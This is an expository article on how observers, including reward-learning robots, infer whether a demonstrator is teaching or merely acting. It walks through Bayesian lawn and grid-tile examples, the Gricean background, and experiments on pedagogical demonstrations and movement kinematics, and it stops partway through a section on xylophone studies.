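# Inferring from behavior whether a person is teaching or simply acting

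## Literal and pedagogic behavior, and how an observer infers which it is

What an observer (the person or machine drawing the conclusions) should conclude from an action depends on why the demonstrator (the person being watched) did it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner handles the raw meat as efficiently as she safely can. If a complete beginner is watching, she might wash her hands more carefully and make sure the beginner sees it, because she is now also teaching the beginner about raw chicken. An observer who doesn't recognize the teaching will learn too little from it, while one who mistakes ordinary cooking for teaching will see a message the cook didn't intend.

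### One walk past a lawn

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a smaller example that can be worked through with fractions. A robot watches a person walk to a goal, either along the pavement or across the grass. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always fine, but it must infer from a single walk whether walking on the grass is too.

The robot doesn't know the person's reward, a numerical description of what she wants from the task. The reward gives some points for reaching the goal and perhaps a penalty for stepping on the lawn. "Grass allowed" and "grass forbidden" are two candidate rewards that differ only in that penalty.

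A literal demonstrator acts only to do well at the task. Nobody manages this perfectly, so the usual model lets her make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The name for this is Boltzmann choice, or noisily optimal choice:

P(a | r) ∝ exp(Q(a, r) / τ)

Here Q(a, r) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and then acts optimally, given the reward r. The temperature τ sets how noisy her choices are. When τ is near zero, she almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random. If grass is allowed and the two routes are equally good, their Q values are equal and she takes each route half the time at any temperature. If grass is forbidden with a penalty of 2 points and τ is 1, she still walks on it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Halving the temperature lowers that to about 0.02. To keep the fractions simple,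 we assume from here on that the penalty is so large that nobody ever walks on forbidden grass.

The robot applies Bayes' rule to this model to infer r from the demonstration d, using P(r | d) ∝ P(d | r) P(r), where P(r) is the robot's prior probability for r. Suppose it starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal person does that half the time if grass is allowed and every time if grass is forbidden, so the odds become 1/2 to 1 and the probability of "allowed" drops to 1/3. If she had crossed the grass, the probability would have risen to 1, or only to about 0.81 with the noise put back at 0.12. An observer who interprets behavior this way, assuming the demonstrator is literal, is called a literal observer.

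A pedagogic demonstrator chooses her actions partly to teach the observer. If walking on grass is allowed, she always crosses it, because taking the pavement would leave the observer unsure whether it is allowed. A pragmatic observer (Milli and Dragan's "pedagogic robot") assumes he is watching such a person. If she takes the pavement, he gives "allowed" a probability of 0, because he expects she would have crossed the grass if she could.

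So after watching the same walk along the pavement, one observer arrives at 1/3 and the other at 0. Each is right if the walker is the kind of person he assumes. If she is literal, the pragmatic observer has concluded far too much, and if she is teaching, the literal observer has missed part of the lesson.

### Levels of reasoning about each other

To know that grass is the informative choice, the pedagogic walker needs a model of her observer. She imagines a literal observer, works out what he would conclude from each route, and chooses accordingly. The pragmatic observer, in turn, has a model of her reasoning. Researchers count these layers as recursion levels. The literal demonstrator and literal observer are at level 0. The demonstrator who plans around a literal observer and the pragmatic observer who interprets her are at level 1. Higher levels are mathematically possible.

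Choosing the best demonstration every time would take a perfect teacher. Milli and Dragan also give a milder rule, in which the demonstrator picks each demonstration with probability proportional to the belief in the true reward that it would produce in the literal observer. If grass is allowed, walking on it would produce a belief of 1 and walking on the pavement a belief of 1/3, so she takes the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. An observer who expects this gives "allowed" a probability of 1/5 after seeing her take the pavement. A level-2 demonstrator, who plans for that observer, takes the grass 5/6 of the time, and an observer who expects this lowers the probability of "allowed" after pavement to 1/7. Another round gives 7/8 and 1/9. With more rounds, the pavement comes to mean "forbidden" almost as firmly as if the two had agreed on it beforehand.

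In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues raise the observer's belief to an adjustable power before turning it into a probability of acting. A power of 1 gives the rule just described. At a power of 2, the walker uses the grass nine times in ten, and as the power grows, she approaches the perfect teacher.

How many levels real people use is an empirical question. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) note in *Communication in Action* that such hierarchies could in theory go on forever, but that in practice their predictive power comes from the first few levels.

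### Stance as a second unknown

Both observers so far have simply assumed which kind of person they are watching. A more sensible observer would admit to not knowing. Call the demonstrator's stance z, literal or pedagogic, and let the observer infer it together with the reward:

P(r, z | d) ∝ P(d | r, z) P(r) P(z)

The left side is a joint posterior, a probability for every combination of reward and stance after the observer has seen the demonstration. With even priors on both, and a perfect teacher as the pedagogic type, the lawn gives these values:

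| Reward and stance | After grass | After pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, literal | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Allowed, pedagogic | 2/3 | 0 |
| Forbidden, literal | 0 | 2/5 |
| Forbidden, pedagogic | 0 | 2/5 |

After pavement, the two "allowed" rows add up to 1/5, which lies between the literal observer's 1/3 and the pragmatic observer's 0. The sum depends on how common the observer thinks teachers are. If he thinks a share q of people are teaching, the sum is (1 − q)/(3 − q), which falls from 1/3 to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1.

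An observer can also use the table to infer whether she was teaching. Before the walk, the probability that she was teaching was 1/2. Averaged over allowed and forbidden lawns, teachers walk on the grass half the time and literal walkers a quarter of the time, so seeing her on the grass raises the probability to 2/3. Teachers take the pavement half the time and literal walkers three quarters of the time, so seeing her on the pavement lowers it to 2/5.

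Neither shift is large, and on some lawns more watching would not help. Where grass is forbidden, both kinds of person always keep to the pavement. If the robot watches one woman do this day after day, the probability that she is teaching drops to 2/5 after the first walk and then climbs back towards 1/2, as the robot becomes sure that the grass is forbidden and that her behavior therefore carries no information about her stance. Her stance is not identifiable in this case, meaning that even unlimited data from a forbidden lawn could not settle whether she is teaching. Where grass is allowed, enough watching does reveal a person's stance, because only a literal walker ever takes the pavement there.

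Because the robot jointly infers whether she was literal or teaching and whether the grass is forbidden, evidence about one also informs the other. If it sees her take the pavement and later finds a sign welcoming people onto the grass, it should conclude that she was literal. If someone instead tells it that she was teaching, it should conclude that the grass is forbidden.

Multiplying P(r) by P(z), the formula's last two terms, assumes that people are equally likely to teach in every situation, which seems doubtful. Someone who knows that visitors wrongly think they must keep off a lawn has a reason to show them that they can walk on it, but people don't need to be taught what they already believe. An observer who thinks that teaching depends on the situation can replace the product with a joint prior P(r, z) and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

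In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe an "uncertain pragmatic observer," who does not know whether a person is teaching or simply acting. In their example, a person reaches for some cookies, and the observer has to work out both where she thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him where they are. They ran a model of this observer on behavior from the colored-tile experiments described in the next section.

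An observer often has reason to think one interpretation more likely from the start, because the demonstrator has signaled in some other way whether they are teaching. In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), later modeled by Ho and colleagues, preschool children watched an adult tidy a table and saw a wooden block pick up paperclips magnetically. For some children, the adult dropped the block on the clips by accident and said "Oops!". For others, he placed it there on purpose without engaging the child. For a third group, he first said "Look, watch this". The children then got blocks and clips that did not stick. Four-year-olds whom the adult had addressed explored the blocks for longer and tried more times to pick up clips with them than children in the other two groups, who did not detectably differ from each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

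According to Ho and colleagues, putting a block on paperclips makes no sense as tidying, so a child who reads the act literally has to treat it as noise. She still sees the clips stick, which is some evidence of magnetism. A child who takes the act as a demonstration can explain why the adult did it, and the evidence is stronger for her because he evidently meant her to see it. By saying "Look, watch this," the adult more or less told her in advance that it was a demonstration. Without such words, an observer has only the behavior to go on.

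### Whether stance belongs to the person, the action or neither

An observer who wants to infer stance must also decide what sort of thing it is, and the decision changes the arithmetic.

Stance may be a fixed trait, so that a person teaches either on every walk or on none. Evidence about her then accumulates across walks. If the robot sees her cross the grass twice, the probability that she is a teacher rises to 4/5, and a third crossing raises it to 8/9. One walk on each surface would prove that she is literal, at least in this noiseless example.

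Or she may teach at one moment and simply get on with things at the next. Milli and Dragan model this as a mixture for each action:

P(a | r) = α P_pedagogic(a | r) + (1 − α) P_literal(a | r)

The weight α is the probability that she picks this particular action as a teacher would. If α is 1/2 and the robot sees her choose the pavement twice, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/17. If each person's stance is instead fixed, with even odds on which it is, the same two walks leave the probability at 1/9. It stays higher because a person who is always literal can easily take the pavement twice on a lawn where grass is allowed, whereas a person who switches would have had two separate chances to teach and used neither.

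A third treatment does away with the two types and makes stance a matter of degree. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, give the demonstrator a single reward that combines the task with the teaching:

task reward + κ × (change in the literal observer's belief in the true reward)

κ measures how much the person cares about being understood, and at κ = 0 she is literal. If grass is allowed, crossing the lawn raises the literal observer's belief that it is allowed from 1/2 to 1, while taking the pavement lowers it to 1/3. Crossing the grass is therefore worth 2κ/3 more to her than taking the pavement. With κ = 3 and a temperature of 1, she crosses the grass about 88 percent of the time.

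Unlike the perfect teacher, the teacher in this version can care about things besides teaching. If the grass is wet and she loses a point by crossing it, she will favor it only when κ is above 1.5. She also stops teaching once the observer is certain that grass is allowed, because another crossing would not change his belief. She then goes back to taking whichever route she likes, so she looks literal to someone who only starts watching at that point.

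The three treatments can predict the same behavior on a single walk. Suppose people cross the grass three times in four wherever it is allowed. An observer would see this if half the population always taught, if everyone flipped a coin before each walk to decide whether to teach, or if everyone cared moderately about teaching (a κ of about 1.65, at a temperature of 1). Repeated walks by the same person begin to separate the first account from the other two. People would cross the grass twice in a row in 5/8 of cases if each person's stance were fixed, and in 9/16 if they flipped a coin each time. The difference is small, and an observer cannot detect it from one demonstration per person. The moderate teachers match the coin-flippers even on repeated walks, as long as each walk is for a new observer.

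### Where the question comes from

Philosophers of language drew this distinction first, while trying to explain what it is for a person to mean something. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) imagines leaving another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him. Yet nobody would say that the person who left it *meant* that the other man was the murderer, and the plan would fail if the detective saw through it. Grice also compares showing a husband a photograph of his wife's indiscretion with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would inform him even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something, since it could otherwise be a doodle. On Grice's account, to mean something is to intend to produce a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention".

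Of Grice's examples, the frown is the most similar to the lawn example. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A person can also frown deliberately to convey displeasure, and an onlooker will usually still conclude that the person is displeased. Grice argues that this conclusion depends on recognizing the person's intention. If the onlooker knows that the frown is deliberate but does not take it as meant to convey displeasure, he has much less reason, or none, to think that the person is displeased.

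Sperber and Wilson built a general theory of communication from this starting point. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) distinguishes an informative intention, to inform an audience of something, from a communicative intention, to inform the audience of that informative intention. A guest who quietly leaves her empty glass in her host's line of sight has only the first. If she waves the glass at him, she has both, and he may conclude that she *would* like a drink, not just that she *might*.

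The level-1 walker on the lawn is like the guest who leaves her glass in view. She plans for a literal observer, who draws his conclusion without noticing that she wanted him to draw it. Only a pragmatic observer would notice this. A demonstrator who wants her observer to notice that she is teaching, as the guest who waves her arm does, has to reason at a higher level still. In the broad sense, "communicative intent" is the aim of changing what an observer believes. Both guests have it, and teaching is one form of it.

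Grice required that the audience's recognition of the communicator's intention be part of its reason for believing. Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, drop this requirement because they see a continuum between showing someone evidence and meaning something by an act. They use Grice's example of a man who answers an invitation to play squash by displaying his bandaged leg. The bandage alone is weak evidence that he can't play, since many people with a bandaged leg could, but the fact that he displays it in reply to the invitation provides the rest of the evidence. A plaster cast would have been nearly enough evidence on its own. Most demonstrations fall somewhere along this continuum. A walk across the grass is evidence about the lawn whether or not anyone meant it to be, and if it was meant, the observer can also draw inferences from that.

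The mathematics came partly from models of how people teach with examples, developed by researchers including Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014). In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with a teacher who wants to convey the concept "even numbers" and could offer either 2, 2 and 2 or 2, 18 and 202. If she drew at random, with replacement, from a finite set of even numbers, the two sequences would be equally probable. The second is clearly better for teaching, because a learner who sees 2 three times will probably decide that the concept is "the number 2". Good examples have to fit the right answer and also count against the wrong ones. Ho and colleagues extended this idea by treating a whole course of action as the example and the reward as the concept. Bohn and Frank make a corresponding point about language in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional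 Action*. They say that an analysis in which speakers weigh alternatives and choose informative ones should, in principle, also apply to communicative actions without words.

### Machines that learn what people want

The lawn example involves a robot because engineers face this problem in practice. A designer who writes a reward by hand can easily get it wrong, so engineers have built systems that infer the reward from people's demonstrations, choices or corrections. The standard technique for demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would make the observed behavior sensible. As Ho and colleagues point out, it typically assumes that the person is only doing the task. That is reasonable for a car that learns from ordinary drivers, but less so when the person knows that a machine is learning from her, because she may then start to teach.

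Learning can improve when a teacher demonstrates pedagogically and the learner interprets the demonstrations pragmatically. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) tested this with artificial teachers and learners. In one task, inferring the goal from a naive teacher's own demonstrations succeeded 82 percent of the time, against 100 percent for a pedagogical teacher. The pedagogical teacher with a pragmatic learner also reached full success on the goals twice as fast as the naive teacher with a literal learner. However, the same designers built both the teachers and the learners, using the same mechanism, so each behaved as the other expected, which isn't guaranteed when a robot observes a person in a garden.

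The robot also recovers more easily from one mistake about the walker than from the other. If she is teaching and the robot reads her literally, then after one walk on the pavement it still gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, when it could have ruled this out. A second walk lowers the probability to 1/5 and a third to 1/9, so repetition corrects the mistake. If she is literal, the grass is allowed, and the robot takes her for a perfect teacher, it rules the grass out after one walk on the pavement. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so later walks can't correct this. A little noise in the model would make the second mistake less severe, but it would still be harder to correct than the first. Milli and Dragan prove more generally that in a cooperative task, reading a literal person as a teacher never does better than reading a teacher literally.

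They also worry that engineers who turn to learning because objectives are hard to specify may end up having to specify how people behave, which could be as hard or harder. Inferring the stance along with the reward helps somewhat, since the robot no longer has to assume in advance that the person is literal or pedagogic. It still needs a model of how each kind of person behaves, and a real walker may not be either kind.

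## Showing and doing in a grid of colored tiles

Milli and Dragan's walkers are made up and follow their rules exactly. In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether real people behave differently when showing a task than when simply doing it. In two experiments, online workers moved a marker around a grid.

### Three possible goals

Sixty people played the first game, and one was left out of the analysis because of missing data. The grid had three possible goals, marked %, & and #, and only one held the reward in each round. Everyone first practiced finding it without help. People in the Do group were then told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the Show group were told to show their partner where it was. The partner would see their moves without knowing the location, and the bonus for people in the Show group depended on how well the partner then did.

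The Show group could reveal the goal by any route, since an observer sees which goal the marker enters, but some routes reveal it more clearly. The & goal was up and to the right of the start, and # was at the lower right. A person who heads right before going up to & looks for a while as if she is going to #, so going up first is clearer. Ho and colleagues counted how often people entered & and % from the clearer side, out of three rounds for each goal. The Show group did so 1.82 times on average and the Do group 1.05 times.

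For #, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the Show group swerved (changed direction more than once) on an average of 0.83 of the three rounds, compared with 0.26 for the Do group. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may swerve to make it clearer that they are now heading straight for the goal. The researchers noticed the pattern by looking at the paths and tested it afterwards (p = 0.03), so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

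### From doing to observing to showing

The model behind these predictions works like the lawn example, except that a whole path takes the place of a single choice. It has three steps:

P_doing(path | R) = the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of each move, given reward R

P_observing(R | path) ∝ P_doing(path | R) P(R)

P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

People can walk in circles forever, so the algorithm first makes a finite list of paths. Each path on the list must be shorter than a maximum length, and a literal demonstrator must have at least a tiny minimum probability of taking it under one of the candidate rewards. The exponent α is the adjustable power from the lawn example, and at α = 0 the teacher picks a path from the list at random.

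In an appendix, Ho and colleagues prove for a tiny grid that a teacher will prefer one of two equally short routes. Goal X is diagonally up and to the left of the start tile, and goal Y is diagonally up and to the right. A demonstrator who wants to reach X can go left and then up (the outer route) or up and then left (the inner route).

A made-up example shows why she prefers the outer route. Suppose a literal demonstrator takes each of the two sensible first steps 45 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent of the time, and then gets the second step wrong 10 percent of the time. If she wants X, she takes each route to it with probability 0.405. If she wants Y, reaching X by the outer route takes two mistakes, which happens with probability 0.01, but reaching it by the inner route takes only one, which happens with probability 0.045. An observer who sees the outer route therefore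 assigns probability 0.98 to her wanting X, against 0.90 for the inner route.

At α = 1 this hardly changes what the teacher does. She takes the outer route 49 percent of the time and the inner route 45 percent, and walks to the wrong goal the remaining 6 percent. At α = 10 she takes the outer route 69 percent of the time and almost never goes to the wrong goal.

The teacher prefers one route only because the observer allows for mistakes. If the observer expected perfect play, either route would make him certain of X, and the teacher in this model would have no reason to choose between them.

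The model also predicts loops. The number of steps doesn't matter under the showing rule, so a teacher may make an informative move, step back and repeat it, as long as stepping back doesn't suggest a different goal.

### Eight versions of the same board

In the second experiment, people had to convey something that an observer couldn't learn just from seeing them reach the goal. White tiles were worth 0 points, and a yellow tile was worth 10 points and ended the round. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone first learned each of the eight by trial and error and applied it on a new layout, so both groups had recently been learners themselves.

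The 58 people in the analysis, 29 in each group, then played all eight again, this time knowing which colors were safe. People in the Show group also read that a partner would watch their moves and use what he learned on a different grid, and that his points would count towards their bonus. The different grid is important because, as Ho and colleagues point out in *Communication in Action*, if the partner only had to play the same grid, the best lesson would be an efficient run that he could copy.

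The Do group took efficient routes. People in the Show group made detours across several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles where white ones would have served, and looped back and forth where two safe colors met. Ho and colleagues measured each of these habits:

| Average per group | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
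| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The groups did not detectably differ in the points they won, because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when it takes them only a little extra time.

### Teaching or carelessness

To test whether people in the Show group had simply played more erratically, Ho and colleagues fitted two models to the paths, an ordinary planner with adjustable noise and the pedagogical model. The ordinary planner fitted the Do group better, and the pedagogical model fitted the Show group better, even though the planner's noise could be set as high as necessary. For one reward function, the planner's best-fitting temperature, which controls its noise, was 0.30 in the Show group, fifteen times its value in the Do group, and the planner still couldn't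 match the detours and loops.

The fits are less informative about how hard people try to teach. For five of the eight reward functions, the best-fitting α in the Show group was 1, but for the other three it was 5, 10 and 20. It seems unlikely that people's commitment to teaching varied that much with the colors. The other parameters also changed between fits, and the differences in α probably offset some of those changes.

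Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to Maximum-Likelihood IRL, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that searches for the reward under which the observed moves are most probable. The algorithm assumes that every demonstrator is simply doing the task, yet it recovered the true reward better overall from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's. The same was true of paths that the two models generated. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching even if it doesn't account for the demonstrator's intent to teach. An efficient path may never touch a safe color, which leaves the algorithm with little evidence that the color is safe.

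### Planning over the observer's beliefs

In the 2016 model, the demonstrator chooses a complete path in advance and ignores any points lost along it. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues instead modeled a demonstrator who plans one move at a time. Her situation consists of the tile she is on and what a literal observer currently believes. Before each move, she considers where it would take her, how many points it would bring and how the observer would update his beliefs. As on the lawn, κ sets how much she values increasing his belief in the true reward.

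Without discounting, the teacher's bonuses along a path add up to κ times the observer's final belief in the true reward function minus his initial belief, because the beliefs in between cancel out. A loop is therefore worthwhile only if it leaves him surer at the end or, when she values early rewards more, if it makes him sure sooner. With eight equally likely reward functions, his belief in the true one starts at 1/8. *Communication in Action* uses κ = 10 in its tile simulations, so raising that belief to 1 is worth 8.75 points to her, slightly less than reaching the goal.

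The new model also explains when a teacher will stop repeating herself. Suppose the observer is unsure only about orange, which he thinks is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. He expects a literal demonstrator to step on it half the time if it is safe and a fifth of the time if it is dangerous. Her first step on orange raises his belief that it is safe to 0.71, a second raises it to 0.86, and a third to 0.94. At κ = 10, she gains about 1.5 points from the second step and 0.8 from the third. If she loses one point each time she returns, she goes back once and then moves on.

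In the new model, the teacher can act differently on the same tile at different times, depending on what the observer has already learned. Planners that consider only the tile can't do this. The model can also handle boards where moves have uncertain results, so that no one can choose a complete path in advance. It takes more computation, and Ho and colleagues solve it approximately, on a limited set of possible beliefs.

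They used it to refit the 2016 data. They compared the full model with a restricted version in which the observer learns nothing from the demonstrator's moves, so the demonstrator has no reason to teach. The test rejected the restricted version for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group but only one in the Do group. With eight tests at the 5 percent level, one rejection could easily be due to chance.

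In *Communication in Action*, published in final form in 2021, Ho and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately. They scored how much better the full model explained each person's moves than a model of a planner who doesn't teach. The full model has three extra parameters, so it would be expected to score about 3 even if they were useless. The average was 3.5 in the Do group and 13.5 in the Show group. Scores in the Show group varied widely (standard deviation 8.8), so some people who were supposed to be teaching probably left paths that look much like ordinary play. Milli and Dragan later reanalyzed the demonstrations with models that mix literal and pedagogic behavior.

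The individual fits also suggest what teachers assume about their audience. In the Do group, the average temperature of people's own choices was 0.15. The teachers' fits include a second temperature for how noisy the observer expects an ordinary player to be, which averaged 1.64 in the Show group. Taken at face value, this means people teach as though their audience expects ordinary players to make mistakes much more often than they do. That would help explain the loops, since a single step on orange would be almost enough evidence for an observer who expected careful play. The second temperature could also reflect something else, such as a wish to be on the safe side.

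### Taking a risk to make a point

Since detours on the colored tiles carried no penalty, Ho and colleagues designed a second game for *Communication in Action* in which teaching could lose players points. Players earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step and 10 for each red tile. Stepping off a green "jumper" tile sometimes moved the marker two tiles instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three times in four, and weak ones once in four. All the jumpers on a board were the same kind, and the 41 people in the Show group had to convey which. They won 50 points if their partner answered correctly and lost 50 if not. Another 39 people simply played the game.

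A teacher could jump many times and let her partner count the results, or she could try to jump over a red tile. With strong jumpers she lands on it a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5 points, compared with 7.5 with weak jumpers. Attempting the jump shows that she expects it to work. Her partner can learn from this even if the jump fails, but only if he reasons about her intentions. If he only counted outcomes, he would learn as much from a safe jump.

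Ho and colleagues simulated teachers for both kinds of observer. Both teachers jumped more than an ordinary player, but only the one whose observer reasons about intentions took more risky jumps. Like that teacher, people in the Show group made more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is the best evidence from the grids that teachers plan around what an observer will infer about their intentions, because a teacher who only wanted to display the facts would have avoided the red tiles where she could.

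The individual fits were less clear-cut than in the first game. The model with teaching beat the ordinary planner in both groups, but by far more in the Show group, with an average score of about 32, than in the Do group, with about 4.5. People in the Do group had no one to teach, so the extra parameters presumably captured something else about how they played. A slightly better fit by the teaching model would therefore not be enough for an observer to conclude that a stranger was teaching.

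### When people do the watching

Ho and colleagues then showed 464 colored-tile demonstrations, half from each group, to about 1,850 new people. Each observer watched one, judged whether each color was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of the observers also read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colors were safe. Two people watched each demonstration under each set of instructions.

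Paths from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5. Being told that the partner was teaching multiplied them by 1.14, which was barely statistically significant. For someone who would otherwise be right 70 percent of the time, a path from the Show group would raise accuracy to about 78 percent, and being told that the partner was teaching would raise it to about 73 percent.

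Confidence rose by 3.3 points with a Show path and by 3.6 points when people were told that they were being taught. So the instruction raised confidence about as much as a Show path did, but it raised accuracy only about a third as much on the log-odds scale.

The lawn example suggests that the instruction should have hurt people who watched the Do group, because they would have mistaken ordinary play for teaching. There was no sign of this, and the instruction's effect did not detectably differ between paths from the two groups, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. One possible reason is that people watched more attentively once they heard that their partner was trying to show them something. The comparison group is also ambiguous, since nobody told these observers that their partner was *not* teaching, and some may have assumed that their partner was.

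In the jumper game, Ho and colleagues had 320 people each watch all 16 rounds of one player and judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Watching someone from the Show group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. What the observers were told had no detectable effect on their accuracy or confidence. Ho and colleagues suggest that this left little room for improvement because observers had only two possibilities to choose between, compared with eight on the colored tiles.

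Infants seem to depend more on signs that an adult is addressing them. In a study by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), which Ho and colleagues modeled, an experimenter lit up an object by touching it with their head. The experimenter's hands were either free or holding a blanket. If the experimenter had first called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants copied the head touch more often when the hands had been free. Without this greeting, there was no detectable difference.

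A pragmatic observer would expect that. If a person who wants to teach turns on the light with their head when their hands are free, using the head is presumably part of the lesson. If their hands are full, the lesson is only that the light should go on. A literal observer can treat the odd choice as a mistake, as with the block on the paperclips.

Hernik and Csibra (2015) found a related effect with videos of an upturned flower pot that seemed to peel a banana. Infants later saw the same pot produce the wrong result. If the demonstration had been addressed to them, they kept looking longer at the wrong result than at the right one throughout the test. If it had not, the difference disappeared after the first test trials. When the demonstration was addressed to them but the pot did nothing to the banana, they formed no such expectation. In Ho and colleagues' model, knowing that someone is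 teaching strengthens the inferences that the action already supports, and in this case the action supported none.

Ho and colleagues built these models after the results were known, so the models show only that pragmatic interpretation could have produced the findings. Still, they suggest why being told mattered so little on the grid. Crossing an orange tile is good evidence that orange is safe whether or not the person is teaching, but turning on a light with one's head is hard to make sense of unless the person is teaching.

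### Which parts of a path suggest teaching

To tell whether someone is teaching, an observer needs behavior that is common among teachers and rare among people simply doing the task. How clearly a path leads to its goal is weak evidence. In the three-goal game, the Show group entered from the clearer side on about 61 percent of the relevant rounds, compared with 35 percent for the Do group. If teaching and doing are equally likely at the start, one such entry raises the probability of teaching to about 0.63, and an entry from the other side lowers it to about 0.38. One walk on the lawn provided a similar amount of evidence.

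The variety of colors a person visits doesn't separate the groups much better. If the scores in each group were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the Show group would have visited a greater variety than one from the Do group only about 73 percent of the time. The share of colored tiles separates the groups about equally well.

Loops are much stronger evidence of showing, because people in the Do group almost never returned to a tile. The absence of loops is weaker evidence of doing, because the number of loops varied a lot within the Show group and some people must have made few or none. Even a loop is strong evidence only that the player wants something besides points. Someone who happens to like orange tiles might also go back to them.

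Teaching and simply acting can look alike when all three colors are dangerous. A teacher then has no safe color to visit, so she goes around the colored tiles, as an ordinary player would. An observer who sees her walk straight to the goal can infer little about whether she is teaching.

The model predicted no difference between showing and doing for the goal #, so an observer who relies on it might mistake the swerves towards # for clumsiness when they were meant to help him. The model apparently leaves out some of the ways people communicate.

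All of these figures come from people who had just learned the task themselves and were then asked to teach it, with a bonus for teaching well. Someone teaching on her own initiative may loop less, or may misjudge what her observer doesn't know. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of misjudgment in the 2018 paper. The teacher in their model knows exactly what the observer believes after every move, which real teachers rarely do.

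### An observer who is not sure

Ho and colleagues also ran the "uncertain pragmatic observer" from *Communication in Action* on the paths people took in both games. On average, the model assigned a higher probability of teaching to people in the Show group than to those in the Do group, by 0.09 on the colored tiles and 0.17 in the jumper game. Both differences were statistically reliable but not large, so the model's output would often have left it unclear whether a particular person was teaching.

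It also learned more about the task from people who were teaching. In the jumper game, its belief in the right answer was 0.09 higher after watching the Show group than after watching the Do group. The difference was 0.08 for the literal observer and 0.11 for the observer who always assumes teaching.

Ho and colleagues don't pursue this much further. They want to understand the first step from ordinary action to communication, so they concentrate on demonstrators and observers with a fixed interpretation. They compare the uncertain observer to a learner who doesn't know whether an informant is knowledgeable or helpful, a problem other researchers have studied as epistemic trust. They also mention a demonstrator who knows that her observer is unsure and acts partly to show him that she is trying to communicate. On this view, a greeting or a meaningful look could be the first step of a longer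 plan to teach.

Another open question is how likely the observer should think teaching is before seeing any behavior. According to the theory of natural pedagogy, children treat an adult's demonstrations to them as lessons about how things work in general. Ho and colleagues find this sensible, since adults know many useful things that children don't, but they expect other relationships to require different assumptions.

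The people who watched the grids without any hint about their partner's aims were in the uncertain observer's position, but they judged colors and jumpers rather than whether their partner had been teaching.

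## Xylophone players and pianists: recognizing teaching from movement

The people who watched the grids saw only a marker's route. Real movements also have kinematics, measurable features such as speed, height and timing, which can differ even when the route is the same. A sommelier teaching a trainee to pour wine fills the same glass from the same bottle as usual, but she may pour more slowly and with larger movements. An observer might recognize teaching from these differences alone.

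In *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, McEllin first studied how people move when they teach and then how observers interpret such movements. He published the work on observers with Sebanz and Knoblich as *Identifying others’ informative intentions from movement kinematics* (2018).

### Striking the same keys for different reasons

McEllin projected a xylophone with ten keys onto a table and attached motion sensors to the mallets. People without musical training came in pairs, and one person in each pair learned four short melodies. The learner played each melody alone while the partner faced the wall, then again with the partner involved. In the first experiment, the learner demonstrated the melody and the partner tried to repeat it. In the second, they played it together although the partner didn't know it. In the third, they also played together,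 but both knew the melody. McEllin analyzed twelve pairs in each experiment.

In all three experiments, people lifted the mallet higher between keys when a partner was involved than when they played alone. They slowed down reliably only when they had to play in time with someone. Both the rise and the fall of each stroke were slower if the partner didn't know the melody, but only the fall was slower if the partner did. According to McEllin, a slow rise gives the partner time to see which key comes next, while a slow fall helps them judge when the mallet will land.

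Demonstrators may have slowed down a little too. The difference in the fall was close to significant (p = 0.06), and twelve demonstrators are too few to rule out a slowdown. They also always played a melody alone before demonstrating it, and their upward strokes sped up over the session as they practiced, which could have hidden a small slowdown.

So a high stroke is some evidence that a person isn't playing alone, but she may be coordinating with someone or just being watched, rather than teaching. Trujillo (2020), in *Movement Speaks for Itself*, describes an experiment by Sartori and colleagues in which people lifted colored objects in an order that formed a code. They moved differently when another person was merely watching, and the effect was larger when that person was supposedly writing down the code. No one watched McEllin's players when they played alone, so being watched could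 explain some of the extra height in their demonstrations.

### What observers take for teaching

For the second part, McEllin averaged the movements people had made when playing alone and built artificial sequences from them. Observers saw a green dot moving between ten blue rectangles. He made the strokes up to 25 percent higher or lower than the original, and made them last up to 25 percent longer or shorter. Twenty people decided whether each sequence showed someone playing alone or coordinating with a partner. Another twenty chose between playing alone and teaching, and a third group of twenty chose between coordinating and teaching.

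In four more experiments, also with twenty people each, McEllin left the height unchanged and varied how each stroke's time was divided between its rise and its fall. In three of them he also varied the overall duration, up to twice the original. These are the answers that each change made more common:

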